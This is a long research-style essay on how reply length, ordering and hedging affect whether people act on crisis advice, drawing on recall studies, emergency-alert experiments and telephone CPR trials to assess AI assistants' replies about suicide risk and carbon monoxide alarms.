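Poor concentration is one of the symptoms clinicians use to diagnose depression, and tests also detect it. Rock, Roiser and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impairment in Depression* (2014), found that depressed people scored 0.34 to 0.65 standard deviations below others on attention, memory and executive function. These deficits are larger than most of those caused by giving a stressful speech, even though the depressed people were tested on an ordinary day. Problems with attention and executive function remained in people whose depression had lifted. Nobody has established how an acute crisis affects people who already have these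 deficits. The two losses might add up, or the crisis might focus a person's attention, as stress does for some tasks.

Suicidal people also have trouble finding ways out of difficulties. *Problem-Solving in Suicide Attempters* (Pollock and Williams, 2004) found that people who had recently attempted suicide did worse at solving everyday social problems on paper than psychiatric patients who had not. This is a reason for concern about replies like GPT-OSS-20B's, which listed five possible causes and five things to try. Each suggestion may be sensible, but the reader has to compare them, choose one and work out how to start, which is the kind of task the people who had attempted suicide found hard. Calling a number on the screen takes much less problem-solving, though a shorter reply won't settle whether the reader wants to call.

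### What patients remember

Research on medical recall comes closer to the content of a crisis reply, though the patients studied are usually listening to a doctor rather than reading. Its best-known figure comes from a 2003 review by the psychologist Roy Kessels, quoted in HIFA's *Health literacy* (2023), a post on a health-information mailing list. According to Kessels, patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what practitioners tell them, they recall a smaller share when they are told more, and almost half of what they remember is wrong.

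Results vary widely between studies. In a 2021 trial in emergency departments, *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients recalled an average of 10.3 statements, or 27.8% of what the doctor had said, right after the discharge talk. A 2011 study of people who saw their family doctor about a single problem, *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*, did not support the 40–80% figure. Patients given four instructions typically forgot one or two.

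These results conflict less than the percentages suggest. If 10.3 statements were 27.8% of the total, the emergency doctors made about 37. Their patients retained about ten statements and the family doctor's patients two or three, so the long talk conveyed more in total. But each statement in it had only about a one in four chance of being retained, compared with better than even odds for each of the family doctor's four instructions. Either measure could be the right one for a general talk about someone's health. In a crisis reply, one statement matters more than the rest, so the better measure is the chance that the reader retains that statement. A long message can lower that chance even while it raises the total retained.

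Philip Ley, a British psychologist who did much of the early work on patients' recall, measured how often they remembered everything the doctor told them. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* reports that 81.8% did so when the doctor made two statements, and 3.0% when the doctor made seven or more. Some of that drop would occur even if each statement were equally easy to remember, because there was more to recall. If patients recalled each statement independently, 81.8% for two would mean about a 90% chance for each one (0.9² ≈ 0.81), and about half of the patients would remember all seven. For only 3% to remember all seven, the chance for each would have to be roughly 60%. So extra statements apparently made the others harder to remember, though the calculation is rough because real memories aren't independent and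 some of these patients heard more than seven statements.

Patients don't always remember what their doctor would want them to. Kessels attributes part of the forgetting to attentional narrowing, in which a worried patient focuses on what seems central and loses the rest. Patients often focus on the diagnosis and miss the treatment instructions. Yet the same neurosurgery article cites a 2005 study in which fewer than half of patients leaving hospital could state their diagnosis.

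The mailing-list post takes its headline from another of Kessels' examples, in which people remembered 14% of spoken medical instructions, and over 80% when simple drawings (pictographs) accompanied them. The post presents this as a fact about patients, but the original experiment, by Houts and colleagues in 1998, tested 21 college students on lists of 38 and 50 actions. The students could still see the drawings during recall, which makes the experiment a poor test of memory but similar in one respect to a chat window, where the text also stays in view.

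### Early, late and labelled

In *Primacy, Rated Importance, and the Recall of Medical Statements* (1972), Ley also found that people better remembered medical statements that came early and those they considered important. A doctor can use both effects by giving the instruction first and saying that it is important.

In experiments with word lists, people also remember the last items well, but not for long. Glanzer and Cunitz (1966) read out lists of 15 words and had some participants count for 30 seconds before recalling them. Counting removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. If a reply worked like a word list, the worst place for a crisis line would be somewhere past the middle, and Benson and colleagues found it two thirds of the way through on average. Prose is different, because readers follow its meaning and can spot a phone number without reading the sentence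 around it. Putting the crisis line last also helps only readers who reach the end of the reply.

Ley also proposed naming the categories of information first. The doctor says, for instance, "I'll tell you what is wrong, then what tests you need, then what you must do", and repeats each label before giving the information in that category. Ley and colleagues reported in 1973 that patients remembered more this way. More recently, researchers at the University of Basel showed psychology and medical students a video of a doctor discharging a patient from an emergency department after a possible heart attack. Starting with an overview and arranging the talk to match it helped mostly the psychology students. The medical students presumably already had a structure to fit the facts into.

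Most people who write to an assistant in an emergency are lay readers too, so this seems to support using headings and outlines, but only when there is a lot to say. The four-part outline that opened Gemma's reply may well help a calm reader remember 800 words, but it also lengthens the text before the advice. A reply with one urgent instruction can give that instruction first and use headings for anything that follows.

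### Less information, better choices

Experiments on decisions are more useful here than experiments on recall, because decisions are closer to action. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues had adults compare hospitals using tables of cost and quality. In one experiment, people who saw only the most relevant facts understood the information better and were more likely to choose the higher-quality hospital than people who also saw less relevant facts. In other experiments, it also helped to make the important figures easier to interpret without changing the amount of information, for example by presenting every measure so that a higher number was better. The benefits were greatest for people who were less comfortable with numbers.

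This is stronger evidence against long replies than most of the recall research, because accurate but unimportant facts led some participants to a worse decision even though they had the table in front of them and nothing to memorise. The long carbon monoxide reply is also accurate, but most of its facts are unimportant.

Choosing a hospital is still different from responding to an emergency. It means weighing several figures against each other, and an extra column makes that harder. Someone who reads "go outside now" has nothing to weigh unless the rest of the reply adds it, as the paragraphs about batteries do. A list of carbon monoxide poisoning symptoms might do no harm, or might even persuade a doubtful reader to leave. The hospital experiments therefore support cutting facts that compete with the instruction more than they support cutting everything else.

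### An alert in the middle of a card game

A Wireless Emergency Alert, which US authorities send to every compatible phone in a threatened area, is about as long as a short crisis reply. Baruch and Still (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Memory for Wireless Emergency Alerts*, tested how well people remember an alert that appears while they are doing something else. In their study, 41 students played a card-matching game for 12 minutes, during which a 360-character tornado warning appeared for 15 seconds. Some students saw it once and others three times, three minutes apart. Everyone last saw it three minutes before the game ended, and then answered two questions about it.

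Students who saw the alert once answered 22% of the memory questions correctly, and those who saw it three times answered 46% correctly. When asked what people had to protect themselves from after reaching shelter (debris), only 9% of those who had seen the alert once answered correctly, compared with 36% of those who had seen it three times. The groups did not differ in how confident they were, so people who have missed part of a warning may not realise it.

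The result is fragile. Only 35 students remained after exclusions, and the difference on the debris question reflects the answers of a few people. The planned comparison of three groups was not significant (p = 0.081), and the effect reached p = 0.05 only after Baruch and Still merged the two groups that had seen a single alert. People who saw the alert three times also had 45 seconds to read it instead of 15, so the benefit might come from the extra time rather than the repetition. At an average pace, 15 seconds is just about enough to read 360 characters once.

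Despite the title, the experiment doesn't show how much mental load reduces memory for an alert, because Baruch and Still measured load in a second part that had no alert. In that part, students had to remember digits or the positions of dots while they played the game. They did worse with the dots (69% correct) than the digits (80%), which suggests that the game draws on spatial memory. Baruch and Still infer that the game may therefore have interfered with memory for the tornado's location and direction. That is plausible, but a direct test would vary the load while people read the alert.

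The repetition finding might be useful for replies. An assistant could state the instruction at the top and again at the end. This would add one sentence and reach both readers who stop early and those who skip to the bottom.

### "Mental noise"

Crisis-communication manuals are much more definite than any of these studies. Vincent Covello, a risk-communication consultant who has trained officials in many US agencies, uses the term "mental noise" for the way strong emotion interferes with hearing, understanding and remembering. Training materials in this tradition often state that mental noise can reduce a person's ability to process information by up to 80%. They also state that people can take in about seven messages when calm but only three when upset.

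Message mapping, Covello's method for preparing answers before a crisis, builds on these figures. A spokesperson gives three key messages, which together take no more than 27 words and nine seconds, and puts the most important one first or last. Each message can then have three supporting facts. The wording should be about four school grades below the audience's average reading level.

Covello explains in *Risk Communication and Message Mapping* (2006) that the rule's numbers come from news coverage of emergencies, in which quotations averaged 27 words in print and nine seconds on air, and reports typically carried three messages. The rule therefore describes how much of a statement journalists will use. That is valuable to a spokesperson at a press conference, but an assistant's reply reaches the user unedited.

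The seven probably comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), a paper on how many items people can hold in mind for a moment. Miller wrote about items such as digits and words, which are much smaller than messages, and he did not study stress. A review by Nelson Cowan (2001) put the limit closer to four for people in general. By that estimate, three messages is a sensible maximum for distressed readers, but it would be nearly as sensible for calm ones.

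No experiment described here supports the manuals' figure of an 80% loss. The stressed viewers in the lecture experiment scored about a sixth lower than the rested ones, and even in the mock prison camp recognition fell by about half. The manuals' numbers are also inconsistent, since falling from seven messages to three is a loss of 57%. The 80% figure may come from the claim that patients forget 40% to 80% of what doctors tell them, but that is only a guess. If so, its meaning has changed, because the medical figure describes forgetting after ordinary consultations and doesn't compare upset patients with calm ones.

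The manuals' advice may be good even though the numbers are weak. Ley's and Peters' experiments also favour a small number of points with the most important one in a prominent place. The word limit is harder to defend. The short carbon monoxide reply has 61 words, and getting it under 27 would leave something like this:

> Go outside now with everyone in the home. Call 911. Don't stop to look for the source. Stay out until the crew says it's safe.

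These 25 words contain every instruction but leave out the warning that the gas can kill. A reader who already suspects the battery is at fault may need that warning before they will go out into the cold. A developer who treated 27 words as a scientific limit would cut the warning for no good reason.

### The text stays on the screen

Most of this research measures what people can recall minutes or days later, but a chat user can reread the reply, and in many emergencies they only have to act on it once. Some people recall little because they never took the information in, and others because they took it in and then forgot it. Forgetting matters little while an instruction is still in view, so the recall figures probably overstate how often a reader would fail to act on a single visible sentence.

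In another respect, the figures may be too optimistic, because a reader can stop anywhere, whereas a patient in a consulting room usually hears the doctor out. In a 2019 review of reading research, Marc Brysbaert estimated that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, the long carbon monoxide reply's 210-word lead-in takes about 53 seconds to read. The recall studies don't measure how many people would give up in that time. The closest evidence is Keinan's finding that students answered before they had seen all the options, which suggests that fear makes people more likely to stop early.

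Being able to reread also helps only people who know there is something to look for. Someone who thought the reply was about batteries has no reason to go back for the sentence about fresh air and, given Baruch and Still's results on confidence, probably wouldn't notice they had missed it. Putting that sentence first, where it is prominent, solves this problem.

Memory does matter for instructions that apply after the person has put the phone away. Someone who has left the house, perhaps without their phone, has to remember "Stay outside until the emergency crew says it is safe" until the crew arrives. A suicidal person who feels safe tonight may need the crisis line three days from now, when the reply is hard to find in an old conversation. The recall research applies almost directly to these instructions, and it supports giving very few of them and encouraging people to save the crisis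 line's number while it is still in front of them.

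## Do shorter warnings and emergency instructions work better?

Very short crisis replies would be best for memory, but researchers who study public warnings care more about whether people act, and most of their experiments favour longer messages. Researchers who study telephone instructions for reviving someone whose heart has stopped have mostly found that shorter scripts get people started sooner. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they study people in different situations and measure different things.

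### How a warning leads to action

Most of the alert experiments use the Warning Response Model, which the American disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen set out in 1990. In the model, as *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) describes it, people tend to assume they are safe, and a warning has to overcome that assumption. The steps are noticing an instruction, understanding it, believing it, personalising it (recognising that the danger applies to oneself), deciding, and acting.

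Personalising is easy to overlook. The person with the carbon monoxide alarm may understand and believe that the gas can kill, but still think their own alarm just has a low battery.

Before acting on a warning, people look for more information and check it with others, which researchers call milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) lists milling among the causes of the delay that almost always occurs between receiving an alert and acting on it.

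The model also lists five things a complete warning should contain: the hazard, the place, the time, the protective action and the source. A very short alert rarely has room for all five, so the model predicts that readers will look for the missing information elsewhere.

### Fifteen words against 230

US phone alerts began with a limit of 90 characters, or about 15 words at six characters a word. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) tested the effects of that limit in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*. They gave each of 155 people one of four messages about a radiological hazard: the standard alert, a 90-character alert with the contents reordered, a 140-character version (about 23 words) or a 1,380-character version (about 230 words). Readers then rated how well they understood the message, how much they believed it, how likely they or others were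 to be hurt, and how likely they would be to look for more information before acting.

Bean and colleagues split each set of ratings at the median. For understanding and belief, 80% of the people who read the longest message scored in the upper half, compared with 33% of those who read the standard alert. For personalising, the figures were 66% and 38%. For milling, where a lower score is better, they were 29% and 54%. The 140-character version did little better than the standard alert. The longest message's advantages were moderate and all statistically significant (standardised coefficients of 0.42, 0.25 and −0.35, where 0 means no relationship).

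*Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018), from the same research team, also found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation.

The short alerts did badly partly because they were hard to understand. One ended "Take shelter now US DHS". People in focus groups asked what counted as shelter, and a mother said US DHS looked like something on the meat she buys. Another version left out the word "take", and some readers thought "Denver PD Shelter now" meant they should find a shelter run by the police. Wood (2015), in *Optimizing imminent threat mobile alerts to motivate protective action*, says alerts this short work more like a siren than a warning.

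How well people understand a short alert also depends on what they already know. Bean and colleagues compared messages about radiation, a gunman and a tsunami. With 90 characters, people understood the tsunami alert much better than the radiation alert, probably because they already had some idea of what to do in a tsunami. With 1,380 characters, there was no significant difference between the hazards. The same problem occurs in crisis replies when users already have their own explanation, such as a low battery.

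Emergency managers in one focus group accepted that only the longest message contained enough information, but still preferred 140 characters because, in their experience, people don't read. Bean and colleagues treat this preference as an opinion that is an obstacle to following the evidence. That seems a little unfair, because people in the experiment had agreed to read a message and answer questions about it, so the results can't show how many would read a 230-word message that arrived unexpectedly on their phone.

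The questionnaire probably favoured the long message too. Its questions covered whether people understood who had sent the message, when to act and how long to keep going. A 15-word alert has little room for all of these, so part of its low score for understanding reflects what it left out. The ratings of milling are less open to this objection, but they measure what people expected to do, not what they did.

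None of these experiments compared lengths between 23 and 230 words. The short carbon monoxide reply falls in this gap, with 61 words and about 320 characters. It would fit in a current US alert, which allows up to 360 characters. Bean and colleagues suggested testing a length of 280 characters in future research.

### A bulletin as long as an AI reply

Even the 1,380-character alert is shorter than the median reply of 320 words that Rein and colleagues found among leading models. The tsunami experiment by Sutton and colleagues did include messages of that length. They asked 401 adults, nearly all of them Californians, to imagine being on holiday on the coast at Humboldt when a warning arrived on their phone. Each person saw one of four:

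| Message | Approximate length | Words before the instruction to evacuate | Understanding (1–6) | "Will help me decide what to do" (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real National Weather Service bulletin from 2011 | 400 words | 270 | 4.73 | 4.66 |
| Revised bulletin | 300 words | 150 | 4.95 | 5.06 |
| Revised bulletin as 11 short messages | 250 words | 100 | 4.82 | 4.86 |
| Single 140-character message | 21 words | 2 | 4.27 | 4.41 |

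The single short message did worst on both measures. People understood it significantly less well than any of the others and found it significantly less helpful for deciding than the revised bulletin. The effects were fairly small, with the choice of message accounting for about 5% of the variation in understanding and about 3% of the variation in helpfulness for deciding.

This result is evidence against the idea that a late instruction is always worse. The original bulletin opens with routing codes and the earthquake's coordinates, and its instruction for Humboldt comes after more text than the instruction in the long carbon monoxide reply does. People still understood the bulletin better than a message that said "evacuate" almost immediately. But it wasn't significantly better at helping them decide, and the understanding scale again included questions that a 21-word message could hardly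 answer. Nobody in the study was in danger, so they also had little reason to stop reading early.

The comparison between the two bulletins is more useful for AI developers. The revised bulletin is about 100 words shorter, gives the instruction about 120 words earlier, and specifies the towns at risk and how high to climb. It scored better than the original on every outcome, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest were belief (p = 0.055) and deciding (p = 0.066). Readers of the revised bulletin also thought they had less time before they needed to act, an average of 126 minutes compared with 156. Sutton and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of this came from cutting words or moving the instruction.

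Unlike Wood and colleagues, they found no effect on milling. People in all four groups said they would probably act before confirming the warning. The two studies covered different hazards and used differently worded questions, and people may need less persuading to walk away from the sea than to shelter from invisible radiation.

### Which parts of a message matter

Longer alerts may work better because they contain more. To find out which contents make the difference, Bean and colleagues tested versions of the 1,380-character radiation message on 468 people, removing one kind of content at a time.

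Removing the guidance on what to do had the largest effect. Of the people who read the message without it, 17% scored in the upper half for understanding how to protect themselves, compared with 52% of those who read the full message. They were also more likely to say they would look for more information before acting, which is known as milling (66% scored in the upper half, compared with 46%). Removing the description of the hazard left people less sure of the risk (33% compared with 55%) and less likely to think it applied to them (33% compared with 50%).

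Readers needed to know what to do and why, but removing the source or the time from the message did no obvious harm. Without the source, 64% of readers scored in the upper half for understanding how to protect themselves, a higher share than with the full message. The difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that every extra kind of content helps.

A later experiment suggests that this ranking isn't universal. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release, and found that the effect of each omission depended on the hazard. This makes sense for location, since someone told to flee a wildfire has to know where it is, while someone in a house with a sounding alarm already knows where the danger is.

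Real alerts often omit essential information. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) coded 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent between 2012 and 2022, and found that only 8.5% were complete. Olson reported the results by length in a talk of the same name for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Among 90-character alerts, 2.9% were complete and 64% told people what to do, compared with 21.1% and 88% of 360-character alerts. The extra space helped, but about one in eight of the longer alerts still gave no instruction. The analysis left out National Weather Service alerts.

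Sutton's team built the Warning Lexicon, a set of ready-made phrases for 48 hazards that alert writers can assemble in a fixed format. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared Lexicon alerts with complete and incomplete alerts in the usual style. People who read the Lexicon alerts understood and believed them more, and felt more confident that they could protect themselves.

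*Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025), a set of conference slides, reports that the experiment had 973 participants from New York, who each read one alert about one of five hazards. The three kinds of alert did not differ in how much people felt the threat applied to them, how able they felt to decide, or how much they wanted to look for more information. A repeat of the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities again favoured the Lexicon.

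This is good evidence for specific, well-organised alerts but almost no evidence about length. In the police-incident example on the slides, the three alerts differ in quality but have 31, 33 and 34 words. They also recommend different actions, since one tells people to stay inside and lock their doors and the others tell them to avoid the area. The better alerts improved understanding without measurably changing what people felt able to decide. A developer who rewrites a crisis reply so that users find it clearer should probably expect a similar result, and shouldn't assume that more of them will act.

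### Does the instruction have to come first?

Bean and colleagues found no earlier research on the order of information in warnings, so they tested six orders of the same 90-character alert on 218 people. The best order gave the source, then the protective action, then the hazard, place and time. For understanding and belief, 57% of its readers scored in the upper half, compared with 48% for the standard order, which puts the hazard first and the action fourth. For personalising the warning, the figures were 60% and 48%. The advantage was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.12 for personalising, p = 0.08).

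Wood's slides summarise this as a slight benefit from moving the action forward, but the two alerts that opened with the action scored lowest for understanding and belief, at 43% and 44%. An alert that gave the source first and the action last scored 55%, almost as high as the top-scoring alert. Naming the sender first may have helped more than giving the instruction early. That would make sense for a message that arrives unexpectedly, but a user who has just asked an assistant a question knows who is answering. Order also can't delay the instruction by much, because a 15-word alert takes about four seconds to read.

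Order had a different effect in the 1,380-character message, which Bean and colleagues tested only in interviews and focus groups. Many readers of a version that gave detailed instructions before naming the hazard were confused, and one said she kept wondering what was happening. Most preferred to learn what the hazard was before reading what to do.

A crisis reply can still put the critical element first, because the readers objected to going through a long block of instructions without any explanation. One sentence can give both the instruction and the reason: "Go outside now, because this could be carbon monoxide." The short carbon monoxide reply gives three sentences of instructions before it mentions the gas. On this evidence, it would probably be better with the reason in the first sentence.

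### What people did in a flood

These experiments measure ratings and intentions. Bean and colleagues instead asked about behaviour, in a survey of 496 people in Boulder, Colorado, who had received a phone alert during the floods of September 2013. The alert told them to avoid flood areas and check local media. About 70% said they had avoided flood areas, and 87% said they had checked the media.

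People who had received more information about when the flood would arrive began avoiding flood areas sooner. Those who had received at least one message with a link to more information also began sooner, by about three hours on average. Fear made no difference to how quickly people acted. Even though the danger was nearby, 29% had thought the alert probably wasn't meant for them.

The survey is the best evidence in this research linking a message's content to what people did, but it is weak. The interviews took place about nine months later, when few people could have remembered what hour they started avoiding a creek. People who were already worried may also have both acted sooner and looked for more messages, so the survey supports giving details but can't show that the details caused anyone to move.

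Even a plain instruction can be too vague to follow. Loudspeakers along Boulder Creek told people to go to higher ground. When the researchers asked how far above the creek that meant, answers ranged from 0 to 500 feet. The revised tsunami bulletin avoided this problem by using a few more words to specify "at least 50 feet".

### Instructions by telephone

In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a rescuer presses hard and fast on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, sometimes with rescue breaths in between. Emergency dispatchers talk callers through it by phone. Researchers can test a dispatcher's script without risking anyone's life by having volunteers call in and perform CPR on a manikin, which records how soon they start, how deep they press and how often they stop.

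Chen, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reviewed 42 studies, 32 of them randomised trials. In one of these studies, by Ghuysen and colleagues (2011), untrained volunteers without instructions started chest compressions within half a minute, while those guided by a dispatcher took two to three minutes. But the unguided group averaged only 1.3 points on a performance score, compared with 4.8 for the guided group. In a real emergency, people without guidance might never start, and Chen and colleagues note that dispatcher programmes increase the share of cardiac arrests in which a bystander attempts CPR.

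Given that some instruction is worth the wait, the useful comparisons are between longer and shorter scripts. The review includes several:

| Change to the script | Seconds to first compression | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out rescue breaths | 72 instead of 117 | No significant difference in correct compressions |
| Simplify a compression-only script | 61 instead of 79 | Deeper compressions, but hands in the right place 35% of the time instead of 84% |
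| Simplify a different script | 99 instead of 123 | Deeper compressions, but hands in the right place 63% of the time instead of 86% |
| Leave out removing the patient's clothes | 79 instead of 109 | No measurable difference |
| Add steps for the speakerphone, clearing obstacles and continuous coaching | 144 instead of 84 | Pauses fell from 64 seconds to 12 |

With shorter scripts, people consistently started compressions sooner, by 18 to 45 seconds. Whether their technique suffered depended on what was cut. Leaving out the clothing step saved half a minute and did no measurable harm. The simplified scripts also saved time, but more people then put their hands in the wrong place. In the last row, extra steps delayed the first compression by a minute but made the compressions that followed much better. Chen and colleagues don't report which version would save more lives, since nearly all of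 these trials used manikins.

Speaking the instructions takes up much of the time. In a study by Hallstrom and colleagues (2003), dispatchers took 79 seconds to deliver instructions for chest compressions alone and 165 seconds when the instructions also covered the airway and rescue breaths (cited in Birkenes, Myklebust and Kramer-Johansen, 2013, *Time delays and capability of elderly to activate speaker function*).

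A shorter script doesn't always mean a faster start in practice, though. Birkenes and colleagues also cite Van Vleet and Hubble's analysis of 519 real cardiac arrest calls. The protocol no longer asked callers to check for a pulse or give breaths, yet the first compression came after an average of four minutes. That was no faster than in Seattle about a decade earlier, when the script still included breaths. The comparison is rough because it is between different call centres. But real callers have to find the patient, move them to the floor and cope with panic, and no script can remove those delays.

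Word count can be a misleading guide to how long an instruction takes to follow. Birkenes and colleagues phoned 72 people with an average age of 68 and asked them to turn on their mobile's speaker. The 25 who could do it without help took a median of 8 seconds. Another 21 managed with instructions, in a median of 93 seconds, and 26 never managed. Ten people hung up by accident. "Turn on your speaker" is four words, but someone who has never done it can take longer to do it than to read a 300-word reply.

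### Better words, and fewer of them

Some of the largest gains in telephone CPR come from rewording an instruction without shortening it. Chen and colleagues describe a trial by Mirza and colleagues (2008) in which dispatchers told some volunteers to "push down firmly 2 inches" and others to "push as hard as you can". The second group pressed to an average depth of 36 millimetres, and 32% of their compressions reached the correct depth, compared with 30 millimetres and 1% in the first group.

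The more effective phrase is one word longer. It presumably works better because people can push hard without having to measure two inches during an emergency. But in a similar trial by Rodriguez and colleagues (2014), only 53% of the people told to push as hard as they could let the chest rise fully between compressions, compared with 75% of the others.

Precise wording can also fix a problem that simplification causes. Birkenes's group compared standard instructions on hand position with ones that used the patient's arm and nipple line as landmarks. Among volunteers given the standard wording, 28% put their hands on the abdomen, compared with none of those given the landmarks.

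Emphasis seems to add less. In an Austrian trial with eight people per group, van Tulder and colleagues (2014) had dispatchers repeat the instruction on compression depth every 20 seconds, say that it was very important, or do both. None of these produced deeper compressions than giving the instruction once. The trial is too small to settle much, but it gives developers reason to doubt that adding "this is extremely important" before a weak instruction will fix it.

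The newest trial, *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 42 Thai university students to Thailand's standard 21-step dispatcher script or to a new one meant to take less effort to follow. The new script had 16 short commands, each containing a single action. It left out explanations and added some encouragement, such as "You can save this life".

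With the new script, 90.5% of students recognised the cardiac arrest within 60 seconds, compared with 47.6% with the standard one. They also rated the task as less mentally demanding, with a median of 4 out of 9 compared with 6. This fits the laboratory finding that stress mainly harms performance on demanding tasks.

However, the students' CPR was poor with both scripts, since none of the 42 reached the recommended compression depth of five centimetres. The first compression came at a median of 188 seconds instead of 260, but with 21 people in each group, this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.217). Part of the time saved also came from leaving out the step that confirms the caller's address, which the researchers did deliberately to concentrate on the CPR instructions. A real dispatcher who skipped that step might send the ambulance to the wrong house.

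The students often waited for confirmation before acting, and most stopped pressing whenever the dispatcher went quiet. This should worry designers of text assistants, because a written reply gives no more guidance once it ends, and a user who needs both hands for the patient can't type a question. For CPR, the best instruction an assistant can give is probably to call the emergency number and put the phone on speaker, if the user knows how, so that a dispatcher can take over.

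### What the extra words are for

The alert experiments and the CPR trials involve people in different states of mind. Someone who gets an alert is interrupted while doing something else and doesn't yet believe they are in danger. The message has to explain what is happening and why it concerns them, or they will look for that information elsewhere. Someone who has dialled an emergency number already knows that something is badly wrong. They mostly need to know what to do, and trying to persuade them further delays them.

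The studies also measure different things. In a questionnaire, the time people spend reading an alert doesn't affect the results, so extra detail can't hurt unless it confuses them. In a CPR trial, the time the dispatcher spends talking is counted, so each step before the first compression worsens the script's result. The 1,380-character message takes nearly a minute to read, so it might have lost some of its advantage if Bean and colleagues had timed how long it took people to get up and find shelter. If the CPR researchers had tested strangers who weren't yet convinced that the patient needed help, a sentence explaining why might have been worth the time.

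These results are compatible. Detail helps when it covers what to do, why it applies to the reader and how to do it. Detail that isn't needed for the first action takes time, and it causes the most delay when it comes before that action. The clothing instruction delayed CPR because the dispatcher gave it first, while coaching given after people had started compressions reduced their pauses without delaying the start.

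In a written reply, the text before the instruction is the equivalent of those early steps. In the long carbon monoxide reply, it takes about 53 seconds to read, about as much time as the largest script changes in the table saved or added. Text after the instruction is less harmful because a reader can leave before reaching it. A dispatcher can wait until the caller has done the first step before giving the next, and an assistant could do the same by giving one instruction and asking the user to write again from outside.

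How much a reply should explain depends on whether the person already knows there is an emergency. A parent who writes that their child has stopped breathing knows this, like the CPR caller, so the reply should start with the emergency number and leave out the reasons. The person who blames the battery is more like someone who has just received an alert. They don't yet believe they are in danger, so they need a reason to go outside, but one sentence is enough. None of this research supports writing 210 words about chirps and test buttons before telling them to go outside.

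A suicidal user fits neither description well. They usually know that they are in danger, but may not want help or may be afraid of what will happen if they call. A sentence about what the person who answers will ask might help them in the same way that the hazard description in an alert helps its readers, by answering a question that would otherwise keep them from acting. None of these studies tested this. If it does help, the CPR trials suggest putting it straight after the crisis line number, where it can't delay someone who is ready to call.

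## What does hedging do to the chance of action?

If the long carbon monoxide reply opened with "you might consider stepping outside", the person would reach the instruction without reading a lead-in, but it would still sound optional. How much a hedge affects whether someone acts probably depends on which part of the reply it weakens.

### Four ways to sound unsure

| Kind of wording | In a reply about the alarm | What it leaves open |
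|---|---|---|
| Hedge about the cause | "This could be carbon monoxide, though the alarm may also be faulty." | Whether there is gas |
| Hedge about the action | "You might consider stepping outside for a while." | Whether to leave |
| General disclaimer | "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please check what I tell you." | Whether to believe any of it |
| Vague referral | "Please reach out to someone who can help." | Whom to contact, and how |

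A referral can sound confident, with no "might" or "could", and still leave the reader to work out whom to call. If an alarm is sounding and the reader blames the battery, they could reasonably decide to call the manufacturer. Training a model to avoid tentative words would therefore not fix vague referrals.

### When an assistant can be firm

An assistant can judge whether leaving is worthwhile without knowing whether there is gas in the house. Under a simple rule from decision theory, leaving is worthwhile when the probability of danger (p) times the loss (L) exceeds the cost of acting (C), or p × L > C.

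Suppose a household has a 10% chance of gas poisoning, which would mean a loss of 1,000 units, while going outside means a loss of 1. Staying indoors has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units, so going outside is clearly right, even though there is probably no gas. Staying in would make sense only if the chance of poisoning were below 1 in 1,000, which is the loss from going outside divided by the loss from poisoning.

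The units are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If the harm from leaving were 20 units, because the night is freezing and a baby is asleep upstairs, the threshold would still be only 2%. The assistant doesn't need a good estimate of the probability, only confidence that it is above the threshold, and it surely is when an alarm is sounding and the person has a headache.

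An assistant can honestly be unsure about the cause and still be firm about what to do, because the hedge expresses how likely the cause is, while the instruction expresses which action is better given that uncertainty. For example, it can say, "I can't tell from here whether this is carbon monoxide. Go outside now and call 911." Saying "you might consider stepping outside" would be inaccurate as well as weak, because it suggests that the decision is close.

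Some decisions are close, and some actions are themselves dangerous. Moving a person who has fallen off a ladder can worsen a neck injury. A good instruction would be to leave them where they are unless they are in danger there, for example from a fire, because the reader can check that condition at once. "If you continue to feel unwell", in the long carbon monoxide reply, is a bad condition because it has the user wait for more evidence when they already have enough, and the gas may impair their judgement in the meantime.

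### What "I'm not sure" does to a reader

People follow an AI less when it sounds unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that readers had much less confidence in answers whose explanations included "I am not sure" than in those with "I am somewhat sure". In a trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

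In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, a task somewhat closer to a medical emergency than trivia is. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's unclear, but it seems like").

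People in the first-person group agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% of those who saw no hedges. They also got more questions right (73% compared with 64%). So the hedges helped, but they did so by making people doubt an AI that was often wrong. A further analysis of the impersonal group separates the two effects:

| | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
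|---|---|---|
| Answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A hedge is therefore worthwhile when the advice is fairly likely to be wrong. "Go outside" is the right advice under the decision rule even if there turns out to be no gas, so hedging it would bring the loss in the first column with almost none of the gain in the second.

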